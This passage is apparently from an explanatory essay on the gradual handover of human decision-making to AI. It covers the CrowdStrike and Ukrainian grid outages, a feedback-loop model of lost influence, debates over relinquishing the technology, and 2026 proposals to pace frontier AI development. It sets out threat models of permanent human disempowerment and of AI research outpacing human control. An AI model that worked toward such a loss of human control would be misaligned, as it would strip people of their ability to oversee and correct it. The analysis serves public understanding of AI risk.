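Still, campaigns against side effects can slow a whole technology. Protesters against nuclear power stations mostly worried about accidents and waste, and they didn't have to object to electricity. If enough places refused data centres, computing would become more expensive and companies would have less reason to delegate work to AI. But a company can run its software from another state or country, so opposition would have to be much wider to raise the price of computing.

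Opinion polls have the same limitation. In an NBC exit poll reported by Engadget, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The New Republic cites a survey in which 75% of people opposed data centres in their communities. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that 58% disliked politicians who supported building them nearby. These figures show that AI has become an important political issue, but most of the questions are about buildings, and none is about whether people want machines to make decisions. Meanwhile, Census Bureau figures for early 2026 showed no retreat from AI by businesses.

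Some resistance does concern delegation itself. A school that forbids students to write essays with AI keeps the task with the people who are supposed to learn it, though it can't easily enforce the rule at home. According to TechCentral.ie, European Parliament president Roberta Metsola told members that they must remain personally responsible for all legislative decisions. Her administration was preparing guidelines that would require thorough checks of all AI output.

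The Parliament's position also shows how incentives can weaken such rules. Its staff have had to disclose their use of AI since 2024, but its members don't have to do so for speeches or amendments. A binding rule for members might require changing the Parliament's own procedures, so members who save time by using AI would have to agree to restrict themselves. In the United States, McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* found no regulation that requires a person to draft a law. Virginia's governor had ordered every state agency to use an AI tool to help cut regulation by a third.

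The European Parliament's concern grew partly because its staff kept finding amendments citing laws that don't exist. Such mistakes help people notice that they have delegated too much. Kaczynski's argument, however, is about machines that decide well. As AI makes fewer mistakes, members will have less reason to write their own amendments, even though the case for humans making the decisions has not changed.

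## Could the handover be reversed or prevented?

Even if voters objected to the handover itself and won, they would still have to take the decisions back. In the dependence argument, the obstacle is physical, because a society that can't run without its machines can't turn them off, however united it is. For Kulveit and colleagues, the obstacle is also political. People might still be able to manage without the machines, with some hardship, but the institutions that would have to organise the change may not want to.

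### What happens when the software stops

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included ones at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but repairs took days because technicians had to restart many of the computers one at a time and delete a file by hand.

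Manual fallback worked best for simple tasks. Airline staff in India wrote boarding passes by hand, and many hospitals postponed routine operations and kept treating emergencies using paper records. But Delta Air Lines, which had aircraft, pilots and cabin crew, couldn't match crews to flights by hand on the scale it needed when its software failed to catch up with the changes. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and took longer to recover than its American rivals.

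Delta's trouble fits Kaczynski's claim about complexity, but the outage is harder to use as a test of his claim that turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Most of the world's computers kept working, so people could use them to repair the rest, and stocks of food and fuel can carry a society through a few days. Everyone also wanted the outage to end. Even after its software caused a failure on this scale, CrowdStrike kept nearly all of its customers.

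How hard it is to return to human control depends on what an organisation has kept. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The power companies restored supply within about six hours by sending crews to the substations to close the switches by hand. They could do this because they still had switches that people could operate and staff who knew how. The imaginary power company that emptied its control room would have had no such staff.

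But a fallback costs money every year, and in most years nobody needs it. A company that pays for one has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, so the physical obstacle is partly a result of the political one.

### One loop from start to finish

The economy, culture and the state affect each other, as when governments regulate markets or public opinion influences governments. These links might keep each system in check, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that they can spread harm as easily as they correct it, because nothing built into them favors human interests.

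Suppose a country requires a person to decide every disability insurance claim. Insurers find that software can do most of the work at a tenth of the cost, and they spend part of the savings lobbying against the rule. The government also has reason to repeal it, since cheaper insurance pleases voters. After the repeal, insurers dismiss their claims assessors and colleges close the courses that trained them.

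Public attitudes change next. Within a decade, most young adults have never dealt with a human assessor. Advertisements describe the software as fast and impartial, and people who ask for a human begin to seem old-fashioned or dishonest. Few customers will pay extra for an insurer that employs people, so the last such insurer automates too. The industry, which now has more money than when it began automating, then opposes the rule that a human judge must hear appeals, and the assessors' union no longer exists to defend it.

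No one in this story wants to reduce human influence, but hardly anyone who could restore it would gain by doing so. An insurer that rehired assessors would lose customers, and a government that brought back the rule would raise premiums. A college that reopened its course would have no students, because there would be no jobs. Claimants whom the software wrongly refused would gain, but they are few and scattered.

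Using one system to repair another can also backfire. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a government that protects its citizens from harmful AI-made culture and so gains power over what they hear, including about the government. Conversely, if citizens get more direct control of the state, anyone who can shape public opinion gains more power over the state.

Kulveit and colleagues don't measure how strong these links are, though their strength determines how much an initial loss of influence grows. Suppose people lose 10 of their 100 points of influence over the economy. A fraction *f* of that loss passes to the state, the same fraction of the state's loss to culture, and the same fraction of culture's loss back to the economy. Each trip round the loop multiplies the loss by *f*³, so the total economic loss is 10/(1 − *f*³), as long as *f* is below 1.

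| Fraction of each loss that passes on | Total loss of influence over the economy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11 points |
| 80% | 20 points |
| 90% | 37 points |
| 95% | 70 points |
| 100% | All 100 points, after nine trips round the loop |

The loop can turn a small loss into a very large one if the links are strong, but it adds little to the original damage if they are weak. Rules that weaken the links, such as limits on corporate donations to politicians, might therefore protect people as much as limits on AI would.

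If people won back 10 points of influence over the economy, strong links between the systems would multiply that gain just as they multiply losses. Kulveit and colleagues still expect losses, because incentives favor adopting AI in all three systems. That is plausible, but it means their case depends at least as much on those incentives as on the feedback loop.

### A temporary loss or a permanent one?

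A society could lose most of its influence and later regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper from October 2026, therefore distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time from how likely they are to avoid losing it permanently.

During the CrowdStrike outage, some organisations had almost no control over their own operations, but they were nearly certain to recover it. In a slow handover, people can keep more control and still be less likely to recover what they lose. For example, one country might leave 80% of its important decisions to AI but keep trained staff, contracts it can cancel and courts that can order changes. Another might leave only 40% to AI but have closed its training colleges and lost the legal power to change suppliers. People in the second country would have more influence today, but they would be more likely to lose it permanently.

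By the paper's definition, people can have meaningful influence without supervising every action or understanding every part of the machinery, but they must be able to change the systems' aims, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements. This makes reversal less drastic than in Kaczynski's passage, where the only alternative to obeying the machines is to turn them off. A power company with two competing suppliers of grid software could replace one with the other without interrupting the power supply. It would still depend on machines and need someone able to judge which supplier was better, but it would not have to accept every decision of either.

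It is difficult to prove that a handover would be permanent. As the paper points out, a society that has not recovered by a certain date may still recover later, so anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain why every realistic way back would stay closed. Kulveit and colleagues' best explanation is that past regimes and ideologies, even those that did terrible things, all relied on people and so eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A fully automated economy and state might not have that limit.

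This explanation is convincing only if the machines can also repair, power and defend themselves. Until they can, the people who do that work could bargain or refuse to do it. Reversal is therefore easiest early on, when people have the least reason to want it because the machines are bringing benefits.

### Giving up the technology

Joy wanted to act before the handover happened. He considered defences against the new technologies, but expected the defences to be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. He therefore proposed relinquishing the technologies, as the United States had done with biological weapons. He cited the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention as proof that countries could turn such decisions into law.

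Somebody would have to check that companies and governments had stopped the forbidden work. Joy thought this was difficult but possible, and that it became harder the more the forbidden work resembled legitimate work. Nuclear weapons had been relatively easy to check because a test releases radioactivity that other countries can measure. The newer technologies have no such clear sign, so Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code like doctors' Hippocratic oath and to report violations even at great personal sacrifice.

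Joy called for inspections similar to those for biological weapons, but that model was weaker than he suggested. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme after signing it. In 2001, the year after Joy's essay, the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections.

Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, remarked that Joy offered few practical measures apart from relinquishment. Kurzweil objected to relinquishment because he thought nobody could separate the dangerous knowledge from the useful knowledge. For example, a biologist who learns to alter a virus to cure a disease also learns something about making a weapon. Kurzweil also thought that the shrinking of components in every industry was leading to nanotechnology, so that stopping nanotechnology would require people to stop nearly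 all technology. He warned that a broad ban would drive research underground, to people with fewer scruples, but he accepted narrower bans, such as one on devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

Joy partly conceded the point when he wrote that the new technologies don't divide clearly into commercial and military uses. But some dangerous products are recognisable. An inspector who finds a modified plague virus knows something is wrong, even if the same laboratory also makes vaccines.

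Delegation leaves no comparable evidence for an inspector to find. The same program on the same computer can advise a controller or replace one, depending on whether the controller ever overrules it. By Joy's own rule, a ban on delegation would be extremely hard to verify, because an inspector would have to sit in the control room for weeks. An oath would not help much either. An engineer can refuse to build a weapon, but one who improves the forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand has done nothing wrong, and neither has the engineer who automates the next task.

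Joy's own work illustrates why the handover would be hard to prevent. He was trying to make software more reliable, which he believed would make the world safer, and he wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe the opposite. But in the dependence argument, people hand decisions to machines because the machines are reliable. Joy didn't make this connection, and even if he had, engineers would probably not pledge to leave faults in software that runs hospitals.

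### Four groups of measures

Kulveit and colleagues propose steps that deal with delegation directly, beginning with measurement. They would count AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, and track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. For culture, they would measure how much widely consumed material comes mainly from AI. For politics, they suggest using the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can still follow it.

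The last of these is a poor measure by itself, since tax law was hard to read long before AI. But the corporate figures would be valuable, because without them a government can't know whether companies are letting AI write advertisements or run power grids.

The next group of measures would limit AI's influence. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue progressively, using some of the money to subsidise human work in important sectors. Such a subsidy could reduce the physical obstacle. If ten grid controllers cost $1 million a year, a region with a million customers could employ them for a dollar per customer and have them run part of the grid by hand one day a month. Ten people couldn't manage a million rooftop batteries, but they might keep the hospitals and waterworks supplied.

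Keeping staff practised at making decisions matters as much as having enough staff. A rule that only requires a person to approve each decision could lead people to approve everything without looking, like the inspector described earlier. Kulveit and colleagues add that limits on AI will be much less effective if only some countries adopt them.

To strengthen people's influence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting tools, and requirements that people be able to understand what AI systems produce. They also suggest AI delegates that would represent a person's interests at the speed of other machines. A disability claimant's delegate, for example, could challenge the insurer's software within seconds. The claimant would then rely on one machine for protection from another, and would need a way to tell whether the delegate was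 any good.

The remaining proposal is to align whole systems, because people can lose influence even when each AI does what its user asked, as in the insurance example. Kulveit and colleagues call for research into "ecosystem alignment", or how to preserve human values and influence in a society of many interacting people and machines. They admit that they lack a compelling picture of what success would look like. Since nobody yet knows what ecosystem alignment consists of, a government could not adopt it now, although it could begin measuring delegation next year.

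"Gradual Disempowerment" also states that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Partial measures could still help. If the links between the three systems are strong, preventing even a small loss in one could prevent a much larger loss overall.

### What the proposals of 2026 would stop

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace this work deliberately. According to the statement, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The two firms that both delegate and both end up worse off face the same problem. As Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier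 Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the statement asks governments to prepare the means of slowing down. It does not yet ask anyone to slow down.

One of the signatories was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that they would also have to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει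 όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the last principle would let authorities block the training or use of a model whose abilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

Anthropic has begun to apply a milder version to itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, and that it has delayed work on its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

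Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts it would be strong enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that a company could meet a reporting requirement without serving its purpose, and that evaluators already working inside the companies have not received the full access they were promised.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. According to Common Dreams, their bill would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, which Casar describes as AI too powerful for humans to control. Casar argues that slowing development is not enough. None of these proposals was law at the beginning of December. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that American AI legislation had largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats took control of Congress in January.

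| Proposal | What it would stop or slow | Delegation it would limit |
|---|---|---|
| July letter | Nothing yet, but it would prepare ways to slow automated AI research | Possibly AI research, later |
| Amodei's plan | Models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities, and the use of new models to build better ones | AI research, for a limited time |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligent AI | Any task for which people would have used the banned systems |

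The letter and Amodei's plan do address delegation, but mainly within AI development. Researchers who let AI systems design the next generation hand over decisions in much the way Kaczynski described. Amodei says his speed limit is meant to keep humans involved in that work. Limiting delegation there may be the most important place to start, because progress in AI development affects how soon machines can take over other work.

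Outside the AI companies, the effects would be indirect. If each new model takes four months to develop and depends on help from the one before, a wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch the cycle to six or seven months. A company would then produce three or four generations in two years instead of six. Governments could use that time to train staff and write rules. But an insurer or power company could keep delegating decisions to the models it already had, no matter how safe the next ones were or how slowly they arrived. Many of the letter's supporters would not object to that delegation. According to a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, almost everyone who signed wants better chatbots, medicine and science, and other wider uses of AI.

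A ban on superintelligence would rule out the most extreme form of Kaczynski's opening assumption, that machines do everything better than people. It would not prevent people from depending on less capable machines, and that dependence is enough for much of his argument. If lawmakers defined superintelligence so broadly that the ban covered AI already in use, some organisations would have to take back work they had handed over, and they might no longer be able to do it as well as before.

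The United States Naval Academy has taken back a skill in this way. It stopped teaching navigation by the stars in 1998, because satellites did the job better, and resumed the lessons in 2015 for fear that an enemy might jam or hack the satellites. Officers still use satellites every day, but they have a fallback. The lessons took only a few hours, teachers were still available, and the navy had an enemy to worry about. An insurer whose software works well has much less reason to train assessors it doesn't expect to need.
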